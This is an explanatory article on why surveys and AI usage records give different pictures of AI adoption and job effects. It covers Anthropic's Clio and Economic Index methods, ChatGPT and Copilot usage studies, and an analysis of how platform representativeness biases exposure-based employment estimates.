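At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau found that 18% of American firms used AI, the RPS found that 41% of workers did, and the executive survey's figure was 78%. An imaginary economy of 100 firms and 1,000 workers shows how all three could be true.

Ninety small firms have 3 workers each, and ten large firms have 73 each. Fifty firms, 41 small and 9 large, use at least one technology on the executives' list. Only 18 of those, 14 small and 4 large, would tell the Census Bureau that they used AI in a business function in the last two weeks. At the fifty firms that use a listed technology, 410 of the 780 workers use generative AI for their job, and none at the other fifty firms do.

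| Measure | Count | Result | Actual US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18 of 100 firms | 18% | 18% |
| Workers at those firms | 334 of 1,000 workers | 33% | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 410 of 1,000 workers | 41% | 41% |
| Workers at firms using any listed technology | 780 of 1,000 workers | 78% | 78% |

The first increase, from 18% to 33%, comes entirely from counting workers instead of firms. The worker rate is higher still because many people use AI at firms that would answer "no" to the Census Bureau. The executives' rate is the highest because it includes every worker at a firm with any listed technology, even those who don't use it. Allen therefore treats the 78% as an upper bound on the share of people with access to AI tools at work.

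The example depends on 32 firms that have a listed technology but answer "no" to the Census Bureau. Some might have last used it a month ago, and others might consider their use too minor to mention, as Allen suggests some respondents do. It is less certain that a third of real American firms fit this description. The German comparison, in which two lists of technologies produced very different rates, suggests that the executive survey has a further upward bias.

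The Census Bureau's supplement and the RPS appear to agree on one figure, but this is partly a coincidence. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, in the supplement, firms employing 41% of workers said employees used AI for their tasks. That matches the share of workers who reported using AI in the RPS, but not everyone at those firms uses AI. Some of the AI users in the RPS must therefore work elsewhere, either in government, which the Census Bureau's survey excludes, or at firms whose respondent didn't report any use by employees.

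### Guesses about time saved

The RPS also asks AI users how much time AI saved them in the previous week. To answer, they have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) puts the savings at 2.2% of all working hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier. The 2.2% figure includes non-users, who are counted as saving no time, and equals about 52 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week.

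*Mind the Gap*, based on a separate survey, estimates time savings of 2.3% in the United States and 1.0–1.8% in six European countries. Combined with its estimate that Americans use AI for 5.2% of their work hours, this implies that an hour spent with AI saves about 27 minutes. Bick and his co-authors are somewhat reassured that users' estimates broadly match the gains measured in experiments. But experiments usually cover tasks chosen because AI might help with them, and a plausible average can hide large individual errors. Time saved also may not lead to extra output, since a worker may take a longer break instead.

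Executives' estimates of productivity have a similar problem. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American executives near the end of 2025, mainly through a survey of chief financial officers run by Duke University and the Richmond and Atlanta Feds. When asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker, the executives reported larger gains than their answers about revenue and employment implied. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue probably lags behind real improvements, but the executives may also have overestimated them.

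### Guesses about jobs

More than 90% of the executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. Among the American firms, the average effect on employment was a loss of 0.09%. This number is also based on ranges, and the researchers counted any decrease of less than 5% as 2.5%. If an executive reported the loss of one job at a firm with 200 employees, it would therefore count as five lost jobs.

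These answers are good evidence that few executives had knowingly cut many jobs because of AI by the end of 2025. Like the answers to the Census Bureau's headcount question, they are less informative about people the firm never hired. Yotzov and colleagues asked some British executives who expected AI to reduce employment how that would happen. The executives expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

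Expectations for the next three years are more negative:

| Group | Expected effect of AI on their firm's employment |
|---|---|
| Executives, four countries | −0.7% |
| Executives, United States | −1.2% |
| Executives, Britain | −1.4% |
| Employees, United States | +0.5% |

The four-country figure is equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs. British executives had expected a loss of only 0.8% when asked in early 2025. In a separate survey, about 3,000 American employees answered the same question as the executives and expected AI to create jobs. Executives probably know more about hiring plans, but they may be repeating what investors want to hear.

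In the CFO survey, executives expected AI to reduce American employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 262,000 to 741,000, but it covers only sampling error, not errors in the executives' forecasts. Large firms expected to cut 0.7% of their jobs, while small firms expected a slight increase. About three-quarters of the total expected loss was in finance and high-skill services. When asked which roles AI would replace, half of the companies said none.

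The CFOs' one-year forecast is close to a third of the 1.2% that American executives expected over three years. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent surveys would be, because the Atlanta Fed helped run both surveys and one of its economists, Brent Meyer, worked on both papers.

Yotzov and colleagues compared a decade of American executives' predictions with what happened a year later and conclude that the forecasts are accurate. But the slope for employment in their charts is roughly a half, so a firm that expected to grow ten percentage points faster than another grew only about five points faster on average. These forecasts were also about total employment, which payroll records show. Forecasts of AI's effect on employment can't be checked in the same way, because no firm's records show how many people it would have employed without AI. Researchers in Denmark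 have avoided relying on such forecasts by linking workers' survey answers to government records of their jobs.

Adding up firms' answers also misses some of AI's effects on the economy. In response to a March 2026 follow-up question in the American executive survey, firms expected AI to reduce hiring over the next year by 0.8% for workers with college degrees and 1.1% for those without. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, consider such estimates too pessimistic for the economy as a whole because they exclude firms that don't exist yet and the extra demand that higher productivity would create. The estimates could also be too optimistic, because a contractor that loses a client to a chatbot may report no effect of AI.

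### What surveys reach that usage records do not

Surveys have these errors, but they are the only source here that includes people who don't use AI. In the RPS, four out of five detailed occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six is above 70%, and no individual task is above 70%. Bick and colleagues conclude that people doing very similar work differ a lot in whether they use AI. An AI company can't find this in its own records, which don't include people who never open the product.

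Adoption surveys also test whether exposure scores predict actual AI use. Depending on the score, exposure explains 5% to 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Clerical workers, for example, use AI less than their scores predict, possibly because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

A worker can report using ChatGPT, Claude and a personal account on the same day, while each company sees only part of that use. Workers can also explain what the work was for. In the RPS, respondents give their occupation, see its ten most important tasks, mark the ones they do, and then mark those for which they regularly use generative AI. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract can mark this as drafting legal documents. Software that has only the conversation to classify is likely to label it as editing. One classification put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under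 editing written materials or documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task.

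## How Claude conversations are turned into statistics about work

Anthropic sorts millions of Claude conversations, whose text shows what someone asked for but not always what job the request was part of. The conversations are also private, so Anthropic uses a system called Clio, in which Claude reads the conversations, describes them in general terms and groups them, and analysts see only the groups. Anthropic uses Clio to produce the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on what people use Claude for.

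### From a conversation to a cluster

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of the system and includes many of its prompts. An invented conversation serves as an example here. Dana Ruiz, a supervisor at Larkfield, the hypothetical support firm, pays for her own Claude Pro subscription. She pastes in a complaint from Martin Cole of Leeds, whose blender arrived cracked, and asks for a reply offering a refund. After Claude drafts one, she asks for a warmer tone and a mention of the 14-day limit, and Claude revises the draft.

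Anthropic starts by drawing a random sample. Its published figures on chats cover personal plans and exclude business accounts, so Dana's conversation would be ineligible if Larkfield had bought a company plan. Each eligible conversation has the same chance of selection if Anthropic picks conversations at random. Picking individual replies by Claude and then keeping one per conversation would favor longer conversations, giving Dana's two-reply chat about twice the chance of a one-reply chat.

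Claude then answers a set of questions about each conversation. For the main question, a small model describes the request in at most two sentences, starting from the words "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". The prompt forbids names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses and all proper nouns. Dana's conversation becomes "write a reply to a customer whose kitchen appliance arrived damaged". The summary omits the names Dana, Martin Cole, Leeds and Larkfield, as well as the 14-day limit and the request for a warmer tone.

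Next, an embedding model turns the description into a list of 768 numbers. These act as coordinates, placing descriptions with similar meanings near each other. Dana's would be close to "draft an apology for a late delivery" and far from "explain photosynthesis".

K-means, a standard algorithm, then divides the descriptions into k groups. It places k centers among them, assigns each description to its nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. There can be many thousands of groups. Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because knowing it would help abusers work out how much coordinated activity could escape notice. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that conversations form a continuum, so the borders between groups are partly arbitrary.

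A larger model names each cluster. To find what sets the cluster apart, it compares 50 random descriptions from inside the cluster with the 50 nearest ones from outside. Dana's cluster might be named "Draft replies to customer complaints and refund requests". Claude then groups the clusters under broader headings.

Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. In the Economic Index, a cluster of requests needs at least 500 conversations from at least 250 accounts (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*). If one shop's staff asked about the same returns policy in 600 conversations from four accounts, their cluster would be discarded.

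Finally, a model grades each cluster summary for privacy, from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the short descriptions and none of the cluster summaries. A model also did the grading in this test, and it was right on 98% of 1,237 examples that Tamkin and colleagues had prepared. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents a way to extract private information from Clio's output.

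### Matching conversations to O\*NET

Clusters are useful for discovering what people do with Claude, but no employment statistics use the same categories. To compare Claude use with jobs, Anthropic also sorts conversations by the tasks listed in O\*NET. The first Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), did this for a million conversations from one week in December 2024.

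A model first decides whether a conversation "possibly" involves an occupational task. This is a loose test, and about 23% of the conversations that passed it were not for work, though most of those still resembled something people do for a living. A person planning their own diet, for example, adds to the count for dietitians.

The list of 19,530 tasks was too long to fit in a prompt, so Handa and colleagues had Claude arrange it as a tree, with 12 branches at the top and 474 in the middle. For each conversation, Claude picks a top branch, then a middle branch, then a single task. For Dana's conversation, it might pick customer service, then complaints, then the task of resolving service or billing complaints. It could also reasonably choose a task about writing correspondence, which would count the conversation toward a different occupation.

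When several occupations share a task, each gets an equal part of the conversation, regardless of how many people it employs. For example, a conversation about a task shared by four occupations adds a quarter of a conversation to each. Handa and colleagues leave out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

### Automation and augmentation

Claude also labels how the user worked with it, using five labels in two groups: automation, where the user hands Claude a task, and augmentation, where the two work on it together or the user learns from Claude.

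| Label | Group | What Dana might do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Ask for a reply and take the first draft |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Paste in each new error message while Claude fixes a spreadsheet |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Ask for a warmer tone and an extra detail |
| Learning | Augmentation | Ask how refund law works |
| Validation | Augmentation | Write the reply herself and ask Claude to check it |

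Dana's conversation is task iteration, so it counts as augmentation. In the first paper, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation.

These labels describe the form of the conversation, which doesn't always show who did the work. If Dana had taken the first draft and softened it in her email program, Claude would have labeled the conversation as directive, even though she did more of the writing herself. Handa and colleagues point out that, because of such unseen editing, the true share of augmentation could be higher than the measured share.

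The labels are also a poor guide to displacement. If Dana used Claude to answer complaints that two agents used to handle, every conversation could count as augmentation even though Larkfield employed fewer people. The link that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found between employment trends and automating use depends on this classification.

### How often the labels are right

Tamkin and colleagues read 200 conversations alongside Claude's descriptions of them. They judged 93% of the descriptions accurate for randomly chosen conversations and 98% for conversations that safety systems had flagged. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the description left out some of the requests.

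They also tested whether Clio could recover the mix of topics in 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. But Claude had written the conversations to fit the topics, so they were probably easier to sort than real ones.

Handa and colleagues checked the O\*NET matching on 150 conversations and judged Claude's choice acceptable for 95.3% at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of individual tasks. In a separate check of 150 conversations, Claude had chosen the best of the five collaboration labels for 90.7%. The samples are small, so the true rate for individual tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 92%. Both samples also came from conversations on which users had sent feedback, which Anthropic's privacy policy lets researchers read, and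 these may not be typical. The task check was also fairly lenient, because the researchers judged whether Claude's choice was acceptable, not whether a person would have chosen the same task.

In a harder test, Handa and colleagues grouped 2.8 million conversations into clusters, matched whole clusters to O\*NET tasks, and compared the resulting statistics with those from matching conversations one by one. For broad occupational categories, the correlation between the two was at least 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It fell as low as 0.70 for individual occupations and 0.47 for individual tasks.

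Some of the disagreement may come from the samples, which covered different weeks and did not both exclude conversations unrelated to work. But O\*NET also contains many near-duplicate tasks, such as diagnosing a computer fault and performing initial debugging, and Claude can reasonably choose either. The index is therefore much more reliable for the share of use in a broad category, such as office work, than for the share in any one task.

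### Coding, and everything else

Coding has been the most common use of Claude since the first report. In that report, tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 37% of conversations, followed by those from arts, design and media occupations at 10%.

Appel and colleagues added business use in September 2025, analyzing a million records of API traffic from customers who accounted for about half of the API use that Anthropic sells directly. Coding was even more dominant in this traffic than in chats. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that one task, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6% of chats and 10% of API records by November 2025. The table adds figures for February 2026 from Anthropic (2026), published in March. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

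| Data from | Computer and mathematical tasks, chat | Ten most common tasks, chat | Ten most common tasks, API | Automation, chat | Automation, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024–January 2025 | 37% | 21% | — | 41% | — |
| August 2025 | 36% | 23% | 28% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 34% | 24% | 32% | 45% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 35% | 19% | 33% | — | — |

The 41% in the first row is lower than the 43% in the original paper, apparently because the later reports count conversations that fit none of the five labels.

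All these figures are shares of a sample, so a task's share can fall while the number of chats about it grows. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of chats in March 2025 to 34% in November. If the total number of chats had doubled in that time, chats about those tasks would have risen by 70%.

The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of chats in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. Anthropic gives several reasons. Programmers were moving from chat to Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs code on a user's computer. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Work therefore made up about 46% of chats in both months. The fall in concentration is weak evidence that workers were finding new uses for Claude, because almost every task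 in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples.

The same caution applies to the number of occupations that Claude use has reached. Handa and colleagues found that 36% of occupations had some Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks, while only 4% had it in at least three-quarters. The 36% figure had risen to 49% by November 2025. But Handa and colleagues counted a task as used if it appeared in just 15 conversations out of a million. The 49% also combines all the reports, so a task that appeared in one sample still counts even if it never appears again.

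The September report also introduced figures for more than 150 countries and every US state, based on users' internet addresses. To compare places, Appel and colleagues divide each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, which gave 4.6 for Singapore and 0.27 for India. Trends estimated from these figures can change substantially with new data. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that US states would reach equal use per person in two to five years. In March, with three more months of data, it revised this to five to nine years. A few accounts can also distort the figures for a small place. Anthropic dropped Wyoming from its November analysis because so much of the state's traffic was abusive.

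### Automation by channel

Automation is far more common in API traffic than in chats. In August 2025 it made up 77% of API records and augmentation made up 12%, while chats were split almost evenly between the two. One would expect this from business software. Larkfield's tool, for example, sends Claude a complaint and passes on the reply without anyone asking Claude to make it warmer.

Some of the gap comes from how Anthropic records API traffic. Each API record is one request and one response, not linked to earlier exchanges. If Dana had held the same conversation through an app built on the API, Anthropic would have had two separate records. The first would look like a directive, because her request for changes would be in the second.

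The automation share also depends on which version of Claude does the labeling. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and classified 49% of August's chats as automation. When they relabeled the same chats with Sonnet 3.7, the model used in the previous report, the share was 45%. Directive use still rose when the older model did the labeling, so the change of model does not fully explain the trend toward delegation.

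The reversal that followed is less certain. Between August and November 2025, the automation share in chats fell by four points, and Anthropic suggested that new features such as file creation and memory had encouraged collaboration. But Anthropic had also switched its classifier from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The previous switch had also moved the share by four points, so the change of classifier could account for much of the fall.

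### When Claude grades Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic added a set of labels that it calls economic primitives. They cover how complex a task is, what skills it requires, whether it is for work, how much Claude decides for itself, and whether Claude succeeds. Claude assigns all of these labels by answering questions about transcripts.

For Dana's conversation, Claude might record that the purpose was work, that the reply would take a person 20 minutes alone and five minutes with Claude, that Claude had little autonomy, and that it succeeded. Both times are estimates, since nobody timed Dana. Across all chats in November 2025, Claude estimated that the average task would take a person 3.1 hours alone and 15 minutes with Claude. Anthropic's earlier research found that Claude's estimates correlate with actual times on software engineering tasks, which is some reason to trust them for coding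 but less for other work.

Claude rated its own work as successful in 67% of chats and 49% of API records. These grades could be wrong for several reasons. The transcript ends before the result is known, so when Dana closes the window after the second draft, she may have sent it or given up and written her own. If the draft misstates the law on refunds, the model grading it may miss the error for the same reason Claude made it. In API traffic, a request from the middle of a longer job can look like a failure because the job is unfinished, so the shorter records may explain part of the gap between 67% and 49%.

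Anthropic tested its new labels for chats against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations with user feedback. It tested the labels for API traffic on internal and synthetic data. It found that answers to a simple question about success matched the human ratings better than answers to a complicated one. Anthropic describes the primitives as "directionally accurate" and warns against treating them as exact. They are therefore better for comparing groups of conversations than for measuring how often Claude succeeds.

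Some of Anthropic's larger conclusions depend on the level of Claude's measured success as well as its direction. Anthropic estimated that AI like the Claude of November 2025 could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth over a decade. It lowered the estimate to about 1.0 point after allowing for failed tasks. If Claude overrates its own success, the estimate should be lower still.

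The grades also suggest that longer tasks fail more often. In API traffic, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. It reached 50% at 3.5 hours, whereas in chats, where users can correct Claude along the way, Anthropic's trend line would not reach 50% until about 19 hours. But people choose which tasks to bring to Claude, and if they avoid those they expect to fail, these rates overstate what it can do.

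In March 2026, Anthropic used the same grades to study whether people get better at using Claude. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about four when it also accounted for the model, the purpose and the country.

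Experienced users' greater success could mean that people learn with practice, or that those who had poor results stopped using Claude. Anthropic compared different people at one time, so it can't separate the two explanations. Experienced users may also write clearer requests, which would make success easier for a grader to recognize.

### Daily samples and finished products

Until 2026, each report used samples from short periods, usually a week, which could easily coincide with a holiday. The main sample for the first paper, for instance, ended on December 23. In June 2026, Anthropic began reporting on a sample drawn every day. In that sample, personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. On April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample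 in mid-April would have greatly exaggerated the demand for tax help.

Anthropic also began to label what each conversation produces. Claude found a distinct output in 93% of conversations in chat and in Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). Dana's output would be an email draft, one of the more common outputs of work conversations (7%).

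Output labels avoid one weakness of O\*NET tasks, because a reader can usually recognize an email draft without knowing the writer's occupation. But the labels don't show whether anyone used the draft.

### Long sessions with agents

Anthropic concluded in the June report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. In Claude Code and Cowork, Claude can work for hours on a single instruction, reading files, running programs and correcting its own mistakes. Clio was built to summarize a conversation in a sentence or two.

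Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to add a refund button to a shop's website, and it sends 40 requests through the API to do so. In the API sample, these could become 40 records, some labeled as writing software and others as testing it or correcting errors. The job would then count as much as 40 customer replies. If Anthropic instead treats the whole session as one conversation, a single label covers all the work, and the session counts the same as a single request for a recipe.

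This splitting has already affected the index. Claude Code made up a large share of the API sample by February 2026, and coding's share of API traffic grew. Yet the ten most common tasks still made up about a third of the traffic, because the separate requests fell into many coding categories. Automation in API traffic also fell sharply that month. Businesses may have changed how they used Claude, or more of the records may have been fragments of Claude Code sessions.

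The June report deals with part of the problem by comparing sessions that produce the same kind of output. Claude rates its own autonomy in each session from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and were higher for 26 of 31 types of output. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from differences in what they produced.

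The difference is clearest for blog posts and articles. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions also used the more capable Opus models more often (54%, versus 10% of chat and Cowork conversations), but model choice doesn't explain the whole gap. Among sessions that used Sonnet, Claude Code was still 0.26 points higher.

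Claude also assigned the autonomy scores, but the number of human prompts is a simple count, and it supports the same conclusion. An office that moves its writing from chat to Claude Code could hand over much more of the work while the index recorded the same task and output.

Anthropic also counts tokens, which gives long sessions more weight. In chat and Cowork, work conversations that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Tokens measure computing, not the amount of human work replaced. Conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those matched to statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

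### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory introduced a score called observed exposure in *Labor market impacts*, which connects these records to research on jobs. The score counts only the tasks that a language model could help with and that appear often enough in work-related Claude use. Suppose a language model could help with eight of an occupation's ten equally important tasks, and three of those eight appear often enough in the records. The occupation's theoretical exposure is 80%, and its observed exposure, in the simplest version of the score, is 30%.

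An occupation's score rises when business software automates its tasks. Customer service representatives rank high partly because many of their tasks, such as answering questions about payments and bills, appear in the API records. A tool like Larkfield's would add to their score, but Dana's chat is weaker evidence that software is taking over the work.

Anthropic's January report offers an alternative called effective AI coverage. It multiplies the share of a worker's time spent on each covered task by Claude's success rate on that task, and adds the results. Data entry workers score high, although Claude use covers only two of their nine tasks, because one of the two is reading and entering data from documents. If that task took 60% of their time and Claude succeeded at it 80% of the time, it would add 48 percentage points to their score. Microbiologists score lower than their task count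 suggests, because Claude use covers half of their tasks but not their time-consuming laboratory work.

Both measures are closer to actual use than the theoretical scores, but they depend on matching conversations to individual tasks, where the index is least reliable. If Claude classifies Dana's complaints as correspondence, some observed exposure shifts from customer service to another occupation. Such errors may cancel out across a large group of occupations, but they matter more when a researcher studies a single occupation.

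A low score can also mean that people use a different product. If accountants gave all their bookkeeping to ChatGPT and none to Claude, the observed exposure of those tasks would be zero.

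## Why platforms disagree, and who is missing from their records

Coding makes up about a third of work-related conversations with Claude but only 4.2% of messages to ChatGPT. The two companies have different users and count different things, so exposure scores based on Claude's records may rank occupations differently from scores based on another company's, and lead to different conclusions about jobs.

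### ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzed one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. Language models sorted the messages by topic and purpose, and no researcher read them. The sample includes only personal plans, so it leaves out business and education accounts. It also excludes logged-out users, users who said they were under 18, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

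In June 2025, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Work use grew too, from 213 million to 716 million messages a day, but personal use grew faster. Writing was the most common use at work, making up 40% of work messages. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing or translating it.

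Some of the gap in coding comes from how the companies count. The Claude figure covers only conversations that might involve an occupational task, while the ChatGPT figure covers everything, including recipes and homework. Work made up 27% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025. Even if every programming message had been for work, programming would have been about 16% of work messages (4.2 ÷ 27), or half the Claude share. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to this difference and partly to Claude's different users.

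The share of ChatGPT messages related to work fell mainly because existing users changed how they used ChatGPT, not because new users were less interested in using it for work.

OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion users and finds that people are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task at work as outside it. The balance between work and personal use followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). The latest data, in *Signals individual data* (2026), run to September 2026. They still cover only individual accounts, and they exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use.

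That exclusion could hide a lot of programming. If programmers move from ChatGPT to Codex, coding's share of ChatGPT messages falls even if they use AI for more of their code. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that Codex produced 64% of the combined ChatGPT and Codex output tokens of OpenAI's enterprise customers in June 2026. That figure overstates how many people use Codex, because an agent on a long job writes far more than a chatbot answering a question, but a sample of only ChatGPT messages would leave out all Codex use.

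OpenAI's business records also appear to contradict the many surveys that have found executives use AI more than other staff. Six months after adoption, early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than executives. Both findings could be right, because an executive who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts as a user in a survey but adds very little to the message count.

The share of users who do a task is easy to confuse with the share of messages about it. TechInformed reports that more than half of active ChatGPT Enterprise users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week. One request a week is enough for a user to count, so the share of messages about this work may be smaller.

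### Microsoft's two Copilots

Microsoft has published studies of both a free chatbot and a product for companies. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers the free one, Bing Copilot, using about 100,000 randomly chosen American conversations from January to September 2024 and another 100,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Anthropic matches each conversation to a task in a particular occupation, while *Working with AI* uses 332 broader O\*NET work activities that many occupations share.

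They also classified the user's goal separately from what the AI did. Suppose Dana, the supervisor at Larkfield, asks Copilot how to reset a customer's password. Her goal is to solve a technical problem, while Copilot's action is to explain a procedure. In 40% of conversations, the user's activities and the AI's did not overlap.

From these labels, Tomlinson and colleagues calculated an "AI applicability score" for each occupation. An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. The score adds up the following product for every activity that passes:

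completion × scope × importance

Completion is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished the user's task. Scope is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and importance is the activity's weight in the occupation. If answering complaints has an importance of 0.5, a completion of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5, it adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the score. It adds the same 0.2 whether it makes up 0.06% of Copilot use or 6%. A surplus of programmers among Copilot's users therefore affects this score less than it would a simple count of conversations.

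The scores rise or fall depending on where the researchers set the threshold, so Tomlinson and colleagues advise using them to compare occupations rather than as absolute measures. The labels are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was about 0.51 between two people labeling the same conversations and about 0.40 between the model and people. Many activities overlap so much that no label is clearly right.

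The company product has a very different mix of uses. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 5.5 million sessions of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which can draw on an organization's own files, emails and meetings. Between 82% and 89% of use was for work. Almost 60% of prompts asked for information or for improvements to existing text, while programming, generating new text and analytical reasoning together made up about 20%. Compared with ChatGPT users, people asked for more help with decisions, data analysis and technical problems, and less with creative thinking.

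In this sample, Counts and colleagues left out educational institutions and data that Microsoft must keep within the European Union. They also counted only chats, so a worker who uses Copilot's built-in function in Outlook to summarize an email thread is not in the data.

Microsoft also studied 37.5 million consumer Copilot conversations in *It's About Time*. GeekWire reported that the share about programming was lower in September 2025 than in January, which the researchers took as a sign that use had spread beyond early technical adopters. The share would also have fallen if programmers had moved to specialized coding tools.

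### How far the records are from the workforce

In *Who Uses AI*, the economists Michelle Yin and Burhan Ogut measure the gap between a platform's records and the workforce with a ratio they call ψ (the Greek letter psi):

ψ = occupation's share of platform conversations ÷ its share of employment

A ψ of 1 means that an occupation's share of the records equals its share of jobs. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American jobs and, by Yin and Ogut's count, 32.3% of Claude chats in February 2026, slightly less than Anthropic's own figure of 35%. Their ψ is 32.3 ÷ 3.4 = 9.5. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of jobs and 0.7% of chats, so its ψ is 0.7 ÷ 8.8 = 0.08. Relative to the number of workers, computer and mathematical tasks appear about 120 times as often as food preparation tasks.

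| Occupations | Share of US jobs | Share of Claude chats | ψ, chats | Share of Claude API traffic | ψ, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% | 15.2 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 7.4 | 5.2% | 3.7 |
| Education and libraries | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.5 |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.6 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
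| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

Office work is underrepresented in chats and overrepresented in API traffic, and the reverse is true of teaching. A researcher can therefore get different pictures of the economy from the same company's records, depending on whether they use chats or API traffic.

Yin and Ogut describe an exposure score built from such records with this equation:

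score = ψE + η + u

E is the occupation's true exposure. η (eta) is the error that arises when people use AI for an unrepresentative selection of their tasks. For example, accountants might use Claude to write emails but not to audit accounts. u is random noise.

Suppose true exposure is 0.6 in computer occupations and 0.1 in food preparation. Ignoring η and u, the scores are 9.5 × 0.6 = 5.7 and 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008. The scores differ by a factor of about 700, although exposure differs only by a factor of six. Collecting more conversations would reduce the noise but would not change ψ.

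### What this does to estimates of job losses

Now suppose a researcher uses the score to estimate how exposure affects employment. Yin and Ogut show that, as the amount of data grows, the estimate approaches

βλκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1)

Here β is the true effect of one unit of exposure on employment, not the exposure score also called β. λ is the average rise in the score when true exposure rises by one unit. κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the part of the score unrelated to it, so a less noisy score has a higher κ.

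The table works through the formula with a true effect of −1 and a κ of 4.

| λ | Calculation | Estimate | Estimate on a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 ÷ 2 | −1.0 | −0.71 |
| 1 | −4 ÷ 5 | −0.8 | −0.89 |
| 2 | −8 ÷ 17 | −0.47 | −0.97 |

When λ is 1, ordinary noise shrinks the estimate by a fifth. When λ is 2 because the platform overrepresents exposed occupations, the estimate is less than half the true effect. When λ is 0.5, the estimate is correct, but only because two errors happen to cancel.

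The last column is needed because Yin and Ogut put all their scores on a common scale before comparing them. Each of their estimates is the change in employment when a score rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the score typically varies between occupations. (The column assumes that true exposure has a standard deviation of 1.) On this scale, the estimate depends only on how closely the score tracks true exposure, and the order of the three results reverses. The formula shows that a platform's mix of users can distort an estimate, but not which of their estimates should be largest.

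### One analysis, ten scores

Yin and Ogut ran the same difference-in-differences analysis with ten scores. Their data came from the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey of households, and contained 13.1 million records from 2015 to 2024. They estimated how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. The main results are in percentage points:

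| Score | Change in employment per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Share of Claude chats, December 2024 | −0.12 |
| Share of Claude chats, February 2026 | −0.22 |
| Share of Claude API traffic, February 2026 | −0.15 |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | −0.14 |
| Anthropic's observed exposure, reweighted | −0.01 |
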